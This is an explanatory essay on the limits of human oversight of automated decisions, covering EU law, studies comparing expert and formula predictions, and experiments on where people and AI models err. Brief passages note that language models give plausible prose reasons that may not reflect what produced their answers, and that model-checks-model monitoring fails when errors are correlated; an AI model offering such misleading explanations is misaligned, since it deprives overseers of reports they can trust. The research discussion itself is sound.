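# How differences between human and machine reasoning limit human oversight of automated decisions

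## What human oversight of automated decisions is meant to do

An automated decision is a decision, score or recommendation about a case that software produces from data. Human oversight is a person's power and duty to check, change or stop such a decision. Public agencies, banks, hospitals and employers use automated decisions to settle or inform questions such as who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview. Many laws allow this only if a person keeps some control over the result.

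In a benefits agency, for example, a program might compare a woman's claim for housing support with past claims, give it a fraud score of 87 out of 100 and recommend suspending payment. An officer sees the score, the file and two buttons, "pay" and "suspend". The score counts as an automated decision, although no payment stops until the officer acts. The officer is the reviewer, the person who checks individual automated decisions. Paying the claimant despite the recommendation would be an override, in which the reviewer replaces the machine's output with another decision. Clicking "suspend" without opening the file would be rubber-stamping.

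If investigators later establish which claims were fraudulent, the agency can use their findings as a ground truth, an agreed right answer against which to score both the software and the officer. The officer's catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the officer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of its right outputs that the officer overrides. An officer who overrides everything has a catch rate of 100%, so the two rates have to be read together. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgment. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice that one would accept from a person.

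Automated decisions do not require advanced AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a system built on fixed rules can make them too.

### Where the person stands

The benefits officer makes the decision, with the score as one piece of advice in the file. American judges work this way when they rule on release or sentence after seeing the output of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. So do child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who see a predicted risk that a child will be removed from home and then choose which reports to investigate.

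A busy agency might instead let the software draft each decision and ask the officer to approve it. The officer has the same formal power, but the software's answer now stands unless the officer does extra work. EU law requires a strict form of approval for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a watchlist. As a rule, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

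In other settings the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. When the machine runs continuously, such as an aircraft or a power plant, that person is an operator. The driver of a partly self-driving car is also an operator. The EDPS cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. It observes that human judgment helps in such a moment only if the operator has time to react and an interface that makes intervention easy.

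In other cases, a person reviews the decision only on appeal. The agency's software suspends the payment, and an officer looks at the case if the claimant objects. The claimant can then give the officer facts that were never in the data, which reviewers at earlier stages often lack. But people who don't object get no review. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this arrangement puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means and knowledge to use their right to appeal.

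Laws and company policies often call all four "human oversight". They are different jobs, so a finding about people who weigh advice may not hold for people who watch a screen for hours in case something goes wrong.

### What it is for

The most familiar purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. Software relies on outdated records and is used in circumstances its designers did not foresee, and the reviewer is supposed to notice the resulting mistakes before they hurt someone. To do that, the reviewer has to be right in the cases where the software is wrong, and general competence does not guarantee this. An officer who judges 90% of claims correctly adds little if the other 10% are the same claims the software gets wrong.

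Oversight is also supposed to fit decisions to individuals. Green relates this hope to an old dispute about officials such as judges, teachers and social workers, who must treat everyone alike under general rules yet respond to each person's circumstances. Governments buy algorithms largely for consistency, then add a human to restore some of the discretion they removed. In the benefits office, the hard claims might involve income records that conflict with what the claimant declared, or hardship that no document shows. The EDPS gives both as examples of cases that a welfare system should pass to a person. Handling them well takes information from outside the data and the authority to depart from the usual rule. There is often no single correct answer, since reasonable officials may disagree about who deserves an exception.

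Fairness is hard for an officer to check when reviewing one claimant at a time. If a program wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another, the pattern appears across hundreds of cases, so an auditor with the agency's records is better placed to find it. The officer may also be prejudiced, and the power to override the program allows that prejudice to affect decisions.

A different kind of argument for human oversight appeals to dignity and holds that a machine alone should not settle important matters for a person. Green cites research in which people found evaluation by algorithms dehumanising. An official serves dignity by listening and answering, and the claimant could have reason to value the hearing even if the decision does not change.

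Accountability requires someone who can give reasons for a decision and answer for it. That person must understand how the software reached its output and have real power over the result. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, and the EDPS treats the episode as an example of oversight without authority. Green warns that when a reviewer has responsibility without power, vendors and agencies can shift the blame for a bad algorithm onto junior staff.

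A reviewer may therefore serve one purpose and fail another. The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. This sets a demanding standard for catching errors, but it is a poor test of whether oversight respects people's dignity. Most of the experimental evidence concerns errors because researchers can count them.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

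Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Human oversight under Article 22 can therefore mean either that a person takes part in the decision from the start or that a person reviews it on appeal.

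Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It would plainly apply if the benefits software suspended payments on its own. If an officer clicks to confirm each suspension, the agency may argue that a human decided. Guidance from European data protection authorities, however, requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The UK's regulator likewise holds that the article still applies when a human merely rubber-stamps the decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

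The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the rewrite would abandon the general ban on exclusively automated decisions. Member states have resisted that change. A June 2026 draft of their position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restates the individual's right but would clarify that an organisation can use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported on 22 October 2026 that the Council had agreed its position but Parliament had not. The existing Article 22 remains the law until the two agree on a text.

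### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how AI systems are designed as well as how they are used. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, including public benefits. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some of these measures into the system and specifies others for the deployer (the organisation using it) to carry out.

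The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the person in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
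- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

A separate provision, Article 26, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The AI Act names a psychological bias, automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, notes that the Act mentions no other cognitive bias and that its drafting history does not explain the choice. The analysis also finds that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, even though the bias depends partly on context and deployers control much of that context, such as the benefits officer's caseload. Enforcement also looks difficult. The Act requires that reviewers be able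 to "remain aware" of the bias, which is less than requiring them to resist it, and an inspector would have trouble establishing either.

These duties do not yet bind anyone. The main high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI inside certain products that EU safety law already regulates.

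### Forty-one policies

Rules on human oversight also exist outside Europe. Green collected 41 documents that require human oversight of government algorithms or give official guidance on it: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about controversial American risk assessments. He read each for its central principle and found three approaches to oversight.

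Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions. Their model is the GDPR, which prohibits such decisions by default. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa adopted similar prohibitions, while laws or bills in Brazil, Québec, Uganda and elsewhere allow such decisions but attach protections to them. Green counts twelve of these laws and bills as explicitly including a right to have a human review the decision afterwards.

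Another fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of COMPAS in sentencing because judges keep their discretion over how to use the score. Allegheny County defended its child welfare tool similarly, stressing that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". In these documents, the reviewer's freedom to disagree is meant to address public worry about the algorithm's mistakes.

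The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. Washington State, for instance, requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that involve facial recognition. None defines the word precisely. Together, they suggest that the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the algorithm works, and must weigh all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm's answer.

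Green's counts cover only the documents he collected, which are not a complete survey of the world's law. He found them through searches, academic literature and news coverage, and about a quarter concern a handful of American tools that were already notorious. He also read the AI Act as a proposal, before its wording was final. The collection is still good evidence of how policymakers reason, and Green's main complaint is that they rarely cite research showing that oversight works. He concludes from his own reading of the research that oversight mostly does not work, and he wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it.

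Human oversight can "work" in more than one sense. A benefits officer might decide better with a fraud score than without it, which researchers call augmentation. Or the officer and the software together might do better than either alone, which they call synergy. An agency that adds a reviewer to make its software safer needs the reviewer's overrides to improve on what the software would have done unaided. For that, the reviewer has to pick out the wrong scores from among the many right ones, throughout the day, and then act on the doubt. Oversight rules assume that people can do this, and that assumption needs testing against the evidence.

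## Arguments that people and machines decide in different ways

An officer who reasoned exactly as the software does would repeat its mistakes, while one who reasons very differently may be unable to recognise them. Legal scholars have worried mostly about the second problem. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that human and machine decisions differ too much in kind to combine readily. Their claim covers decisions with serious effects on people, such as sentencing, hiring and lending, and largely leaves aside uses such as farming and manufacturing. Social scientists began comparing expert judgment with simple formulas in the 1920s, and their results mostly favour the formulas.

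### Two arguments for machines

Solove and Matsumi dispute two common reasons for optimism about automated decisions. One, the "Awful Human Argument", holds that people often decide badly and that a machine can do better without being brilliant. Two officers may decide the same claim differently, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such unwanted variability "noise". A fixed formula has no noise, because the same inputs always give the same output, and it uses no mental shortcuts. Sunstein accepts that a formula can reproduce discrimination in its data, but he thinks a properly built one still has great promise for government.

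According to the "Better Together Argument" for augmentation, a person decides better with a machine than alone. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on this argument in *Loomis* when it described the COMPAS score as giving the judge "more complete information". The argument is very strong in theory, because a perfectly rational judge can always ignore extra information and so cannot be hurt by it. Any score with some bearing on the case should therefore help.

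Solove and Matsumi reply that a machine's decision differs in kind from a human one, rather than being an improved version of it. That alone does not defeat the second argument, because two checkers with different weaknesses can catch each other's errors. The differences harm oversight only when they stop the reviewer from telling whose answer to trust or draw attention away from something the reviewer should consider.

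### Numbers, feelings and goals

Machines handle quantities well, and Solove and Matsumi think this distorts decisions that also depend on things that are hard to count. Their example is the *U.S. News and World Report* ranking of American law schools, which puts very different institutions in a single ordered list. Databases have a similar defect because they record what people did but not why. A benefits record might show three months of undeclared wages but not that the wages paid for a dying parent's care.

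The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996), who favour formulas, answer this in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* by separating the kind of data from the way someone combines them. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn". In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a scale to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items came from social histories and psychiatric examinations, and some were as impressionistic as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, against 52% for the hospital's psychiatrists.

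So the information is lost earlier than Solove and Matsumi suggest, when somebody decides what to record. This narrower complaint still matters for oversight, because an officer who reads only the fields that the software reads is missing the same information. Talking to the claimant may recover it.

Solove and Matsumi also argue that machines lack emotion, and that emotion is part of good judgment. They draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions involve awareness of what is valuable. For example, an officer who feels uneasy about cutting off a family's rent assistance has noticed something relevant. Solove and Matsumi accept that emotion can also make decisions worse. A machine without feelings can still produce decisions that reflect values, because its designers chose what it predicts and how high a score triggers action. But the reviewer does not see those choices.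 Predicting reoffending does not establish how much that risk should count in a sentence, and a judge might check the prediction carefully without ever asking how much weight it should have.

The argument about goals is the strongest. The question of whether a defendant committed a crime can have a correct answer, but the question of how long the sentence should be often doesn't, because it depends on what punishment is for. Even predictions of reoffending are hard to score, because the sentence affects whether a person reoffends, through time in prison, training and the company they keep after release. Similarly, a college may want consistent standards, a balanced class and room for an unusual applicant, and no fact about the applicants determines how to trade these off. Somebody has to make these choices, even if people make them badly, and accurate predictions do not give a machine's designers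 the authority to do so.

Solove and Matsumi defend human inconsistency, arguing that a prejudice does less harm when officials apply it unevenly than when software applies it to every case. They are right that software spreads a prejudice to more cases. But a consistent fault is also easier to find, and a developer can correct it once for everybody, whereas an agency would struggle even to detect the separate prejudices of dozens of officers.

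### Rules that are hard to follow and rules that make no sense

Even when the goal is clear, a reviewer may not understand how the software reaches its decisions. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell traced part of this difficulty to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and human-scale reasoning. In machine learning, programmers supply past cases with known outcomes instead of writing the decision rule themselves. An algorithm then adjusts numerical weights until the model's predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The weights need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason.

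A model's decisions are also harder to follow when it uses many variables, or dimensions. An officer might manage to think about ten facts, which form 45 pairs. A model with 200 variables has 19,900 pairs, and the two variables in any pair may together affect the score in a way that neither does alone.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapt Burrell's account. They set aside secrecy and the need for technical expertise, because decisions made without computers can also be secret or specialised. They argue that two other properties distinguish machine learning. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold.

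Their minimum standard for following a model is being able to run it in one's head: given the inputs, a person can work out the output. Four mathematical properties make this easier:

- in a linear model, each extra £100 of undeclared income adds the same amount to the fraud score;
- in a monotonic model, more undeclared income never lowers the score if it has raised it before;
- in a continuous model, a tiny change in income never makes the score jump;
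- in a model of low dimensionality, there are few variables to keep in mind.

An officer cannot predict how software with none of these properties will handle the next claim, and so has little basis for noticing when it does something odd.

A nonintuitive model can be very simple. Suppose the agency's software adds ten points to the score of any claim that arrives between two and four in the morning, because such claims were more often fraudulent in the past. The officer understands this rule completely but cannot tell whether it is picking up fraudsters who work at night or penalising nurses on late shifts. A list of the factors behind the score would not help, since the officer already knows the factor. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. They doubt that requiring models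 to use causes instead of correlations would solve the problem, because the true causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

A reviewer's intuition can identify rules that are obviously sensible or obviously absurd, but much of the value of machine learning lies in real patterns that people would never have guessed. Reviewers lose the benefit of those patterns if they override all strange-looking scores, but they are no longer checking the system if they accept them all.

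The argument applies to some systems much more than others, since many government tools use short formulas that an officer could work through on paper. People cannot always explain their judgements either. Bolander (2019), in *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?*, discusses software that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and remarks that nobody would expect a human call-taker to explain exactly which sounds made them suspect one. Organisations rely on such hunches, but they usually know something about the colleague who has them.

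### Consistent rules and discretion

Human oversight has conflicting purposes when an agency wants both the consistency of software and the discretion of officials. The two clash whenever an officer overrides the software because of individual circumstances, and Green objects that policies rarely explain which should prevail.

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS risk score. Green replies that a score is useless if it is allowed only to confirm what a judge would have done anyway, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Austria's public employment service similarly praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers, then answered critics by calling it merely a "second opinion".

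European data protection authorities and the UK regulator advise that if reviewers agree with the software too often, the decisions may count as solely automated. This gives agencies a reason to want some overrides but doesn't help them decide which decisions to override.

Discretion and consistency do conflict, but in fewer cases than Green's description suggests. If every officer overrides the software when a suspicious deposit proves to be a refund, they are consistently applying a better rule, which the agency could write into the program. The two conflict only in circumstances that nobody could list in advance or about which reasonable officials disagree. How often such circumstances arise, and how well people recognise them, are partly empirical questions.

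### The record of statistical prediction

Psychologists distinguish clinical prediction, in which an expert thinks over the facts and reaches a conclusion, from statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts. The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. For each parolee, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

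In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical method. The statistical method did as well or better in every one. In 1996 Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies, covering outcomes from medical diagnoses to bankruptcies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the expert was clearly better in eight. They counted a method as clearly better if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. In most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. Their experience and training made little or no difference.

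In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout base a "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling" on this record. The rule states that, for social prediction, statistical rules are at least as reliable as experts who use the same evidence, and usually more reliable.

In Pennsylvania, a simple formula predicted how parolees would fare better than the interviewers who had met them. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes 743 parole decisions from the late 1970s. An interviewer met each prisoner, rated the risk of future crime and made a recommendation. The parole board followed the recommendation in every case but one, which suggests that people can approve other people's judgments as uncritically as they approve a machine's. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation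 above 0.06 with any of the parole outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts about the prisoner's record had a correlation of 0.22.

The formula is still weak, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the interviewers, because the prisoners they thought most dangerous mostly stayed in prison, where nobody could test the prediction. But the board refused parole in only 15% of cases, so this unfairness probably does not explain the whole difference.

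Dawes and colleagues explain the general result by splitting an expert's judgments into three parts. The first behaves like a weighted sum of the facts. The second is stable but doesn't fit a weighted sum, and might be called intuition. The third is random variation. Across many studies, only the first part is related to what later happens. Experts seem to know roughly which facts matter but apply that knowledge inconsistently. For example, when pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, their overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined their ratings of nine separate features did predict survival, though modestly.

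People who value the discretion to make exceptions to a formula may seldom use it. At the University of Oregon, Dawes told colleagues on a graduate admissions committee that they would see only applicants above a cut-off based on grades and test scores. Dawes then secretly included some applicants from below the cut-off who had other particular strengths. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength. The test compared the formula with the committee's choices, not with how well the students would have done.

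All these studies need outcomes that researchers can count, so they have little bearing on what a just criminal sentence would be. Most of them also compare an expert's predictions with a formula's, whereas a reviewer sees the formula's answer and decides whether to replace it. Grove and Meehl excluded some comparisons in which experts could decline to predict the hardest cases. This avoided giving the experts an unfair advantage, but a reviewer has much the same freedom, since the job is to change a few decisions and leave the rest alone.

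Supporters of formulas are sceptical about that job too. Grove and Meehl argue that people cannot always use both methods, as some say they do, because the methods often disagree. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts failure, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. Like Solove and Matsumi, they doubt that adding a person to a formula combines the strengths of both, but the psychologists would usually remove the person, while the lawyers would hesitate to use the formula.

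### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for overriding a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would override the formula. The broken leg is easy to verify and will almost certainly keep the professor from going, but such injuries are too rare for the formula's data to have covered them.

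A benefits officer meets less obvious cases. Suppose the software gives 100 claims a fraud score of 87 and recommends suspending all of them, and 90 are fraudulent. An officer who approves every recommendation makes ten errors, each of which harms an honest claimant. But some files contain a bank letter saying that the deposit that raised the score was a refund. Six of the ten honest claimants have such a letter, and two of the 90 fraudulent ones have forged one. An officer who pays these eight claims corrects six errors and makes two new ones, which reduces the total from ten to six.

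Another officer telephones all the claimants and pays those who sound sincere. Eight of the ten honest claimants sound sincere, but so do 45 of the fraudulent ones. The officer's impression is informative, because honest people are more likely to sound sincere. But acting on it corrects eight errors and creates 45, so the total rises from ten to 47, even though this officer has the higher catch rate (80% against 60%).

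The letter shifts the odds much further than the sincere voice does. Before the officer learns anything more, the odds are nine to one that a claim with this score is fraudulent. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a new fact makes honesty the more likely explanation only if it is more than nine times as common among honest claimants as among fraudulent ones. The letter is 27 times as common among honest claimants (60% against about 2%), but the sincere voice is only 1.6 times as common (80% against 50%). This threshold rises with the software's accuracy. If 99 of the 100 claims were fraudulent, the fact would have to be more than 99 times as common among honest claimants.

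Counting errors in this way treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the agency considers it six times worse to suspend an honest claimant than to pay a fraudulent one. Then the sincere voice justifies an override, because the eight corrected errors count for 48 and the 45 new ones still count for 45. If the agency considers it more than nine times worse, it should not suspend anyone on this score alone. How much worse is a value judgment of the kind Solove and Matsumi have in mind, and neither the software's accuracy nor the officer's insight determines it.

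People who know a formula's answer tend to depart from it too often. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judged which candidates had won baseball's Most Valuable Player award. Participants were correctly told that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 right answers. Baseball experts and non-experts both averaged fewer, and the experts did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they used the rule less often. An earlier study found the same pattern when experts used a simple rule to make psychiatric diagnoses. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tested how people use a formula's answers in only a few settings.

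People do sometimes know something relevant that a formula leaves out, especially in medicine. In one study, a specialist who had examined intensive-care patients predicted their outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. Dawes and colleagues suspect that the examination revealed signs that the score lacked. Such an advantage may not last, because developers can add any sign that recurs and can be recorded. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted which patients would survive to leave hospital better than doctors did.

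A person's forecast can also be averaged with a formula's, which uses the person's extra knowledge without requiring anyone to choose between the two. Dawes and colleagues cite a business study that recommended "50% model and 50% manager". The managers had information that the model lacked, and averaging allowed that information to influence the forecast without overriding the model. This suits a sales forecast better than a benefits claim, where somebody must either pay the benefit or suspend it.

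### When the machine reads and writes

Most of this debate concerns formulas and scores. Even Solove and Matsumi, who wrote for a symposium about ChatGPT, mainly use risk scores, rankings and test results as examples. Language models are AI systems that are trained on text and produce text, including arguments and reasons, so some of the contrasts between people and machines used in the debate no longer apply to them. In 2019 Bolander could still observe that chess was easy for computers and hard for people while small talk was the reverse, and thought it conceivable that people would always be better at using language.

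The contrast between numbers and words has weakened most. A language model can read the bank letter, the claimant's account and the caseworker's notes without anyone first turning them into numerical fields, and it can find the explanation for the deposit in the letter. The officer then has an advantage only in knowing facts that are not in the file, such as something the claimant mentioned in the waiting room. That advantage shrinks if an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) can write to the claimant for the missing information.

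The claim that machines are unable to weigh competing considerations is also less plausible than it used to be. A language model asked whether hardship justifies an exception can set out the arguments on each side and recommend an answer. But the claim can instead mean that machines lack the authority to weigh such considerations, and better technology does not refute that. A model can produce a fluent argument that a wrongful suspension is six times as bad as a wrongful payment, or three times, but the agency still has to choose a figure and take responsibility for it.

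The difficulty that Burrell described remains and has probably grown, since a large language model has billions of weights and no officer could work through its calculations in their head. Older software might produce a bare score or a baffling correlation, which at least looked strange to the reviewer. A language model gives reasons in ordinary prose that are likely to seem sensible, whether or not they reflect what produced the answer. Selbst and Barocas's standard for understanding is therefore more useful than the prose. Under that standard, an officer understands the model when they can predict what it would recommend if one fact in the file were different.

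Consistency has traditionally been a strength of machines, but language models are less consistent. They usually choose their words partly at random, and a small change in the wording of a request can alter the answer. Developers can remove the randomness more easily than the sensitivity to wording. The formulas in Grove and Meehl's 136 studies gave the same weight to the same fact every time, which was a large part of why they did so well. An agency that replaces its fraud score with a language model cannot assume that the old results apply to it, and would have to compare the model's decisions with its officers' on the same claims.

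## Experiments comparing human and machine errors

An agency that compares its software with its officers on the same claims needs to know which claims each gets wrong, as well as how many. Suppose the software and an officer, working separately, each judge 80 out of 100 claims correctly. The officer may be wrong about all, some or none of the 20 claims that the software gets wrong.

### Error consistency

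Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. It counts how often two judges agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong, and discounts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Suppose the officer and the software agree on 74 of the 100 claims. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would still be right on 64% of claims (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses the excess as a share of the largest excess possible:

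kappa = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

Kappa is 1 when two judges err on exactly the same cases and 0 when their errors overlap no more than chance would predict.

At these accuracies, a kappa of 0.19 means that the officer and the software are both wrong on seven claims and each is wrong alone on another 13. Their different errors can help review, because the officer would have correctly decided 13 of the 20 claims that the software got wrong. But the officer would also have got 13 claims wrong that the software got right. An officer who replaced every recommendation with their own judgment would therefore be no more accurate than the software, so the benefit of review depends on knowing which disagreements to act on.

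Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 neural networks that classified pictures. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. People and networks both classified about 96% of ordinary photographs correctly, which left few errors to compare, so most of the pictures were deliberately strange. Some were silhouettes or line drawings, and others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and a standard network called ResNet-50. But ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.71 with a network of quite different design, which its developers had modelled on the brain's visual system.

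Low error consistency is good evidence that two judges use different methods, but high consistency doesn't prove they use the same one. The measure also ignores which wrong answer each judge gave. Small samples are another problem, since some of these comparisons used only 160 pictures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) gives methods for calculating the margin of error and planning larger studies.

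### Patterns that people do not perceive

Part of the difference comes from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that predicts the right answer in its training data but has little to do with the task. Networks trained on photographs often rely on texture more than shape. They may label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, while people still see a cat. Benefits software could similarly learn that claims from one office are usually fraudulent because investigators once concentrated on that office. The shortcut would work on old claims but fail once the investigators moved elsewhere.

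Adversarial examples are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that these errors can arise from patterns that people cannot see but that help models classify ordinary images. They altered photographs slightly until a network misclassified them, for instance by taking a dog for a cat. They then labelled each photograph with the network's mistaken answer and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network classified many unaltered photographs correctly, so the invisible patterns must have carried real information about cats and dogs. A reviewer who looks at such a picture cannot see some of the evidence behind the machine's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

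These experiments used image classifiers that are now old. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared a decade of models that describe pictures in words. On the harder of two sets of scenes, the earlier models wrote worse descriptions than even the lowest-ranked human ones, while recent models wrote descriptions similar to people's.

### People and language models on the same tasks

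*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes a test that resembles an officer's search through case files. People and AI agents used the same search tool to answer 500 questions about 800 documents, including financial filings and government reports. The people and the best agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, each answered about 82% correctly, but they often missed different questions, with a kappa of only 0.24. The people correctly answered 54 of the roughly 90 questions the agent got wrong, and the agent correctly answered 53 that the people got wrong. Pairs of models with similar accuracy had more errors in common, with a kappa of about 0.43.

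The people and the agent also tended to fail for different reasons. When only the people were wrong, they had usually found the right page and misread it. When only the agent was wrong, it was as likely to have missed the right document or page as to have misread it.

Doctors and language models also miss different diagnoses. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models, including GPT-4, on 2,133 written cases. Each model listed five possible diagnoses, and the correct one was missing in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of those cases, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. A weighted vote of physicians and models did better than either group alone. But the physicians answered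 without seeing the models' diagnoses, and a formula combined the answers, so the study doesn't show that a physician reviewing a model's diagnosis would correct it.

Doctors had much less to add to a newer model's diagnoses. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with groups of senior and intermediate physicians on 40 cases. A group counted as correct on a case if more than half its members were. The senior physicians and the model were both correct on 23 cases, the model alone was correct on 13, and neither was correct on the other four. Neither group of physicians was correct on any case the model got wrong. Individual physicians may have known some of the answers their group missed, but a typical reviewer from either group could not have corrected any of the model's four errors and could have wrongly overruled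 at least 13 of its correct diagnoses.

Models that beat specialists can still fail at tasks most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 short problems, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models were most accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (98%) and least accurate on vision (83%). People showed the reverse order, scoring 76% on the mathematical and rule-following tasks and 84% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to be more accurate in the categories where people were less accurate.

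The two sets of problems differed, and the researchers kept only problems on which at least one model had failed, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work. The evidence for the reversed order is stronger, because five models also showed it when tested on all the problems that people attempted.

On some reasoning tasks, however, people and models make similar mistakes. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) found that models, like people, make more logical errors when a problem is abstract or conflicts with prior knowledge. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 models on everyday reasoning and found similar inconsistencies in both, even between questions that differed by a single word. These similarities are unsurprising because the models learn from human writing, but a reviewer who is prone to the same mistakes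 as a model is less likely to catch them.

### Errors that models share

An agency might use a second model to check the first instead of paying an officer to do it. That works best if the two models err on different cases, and they often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

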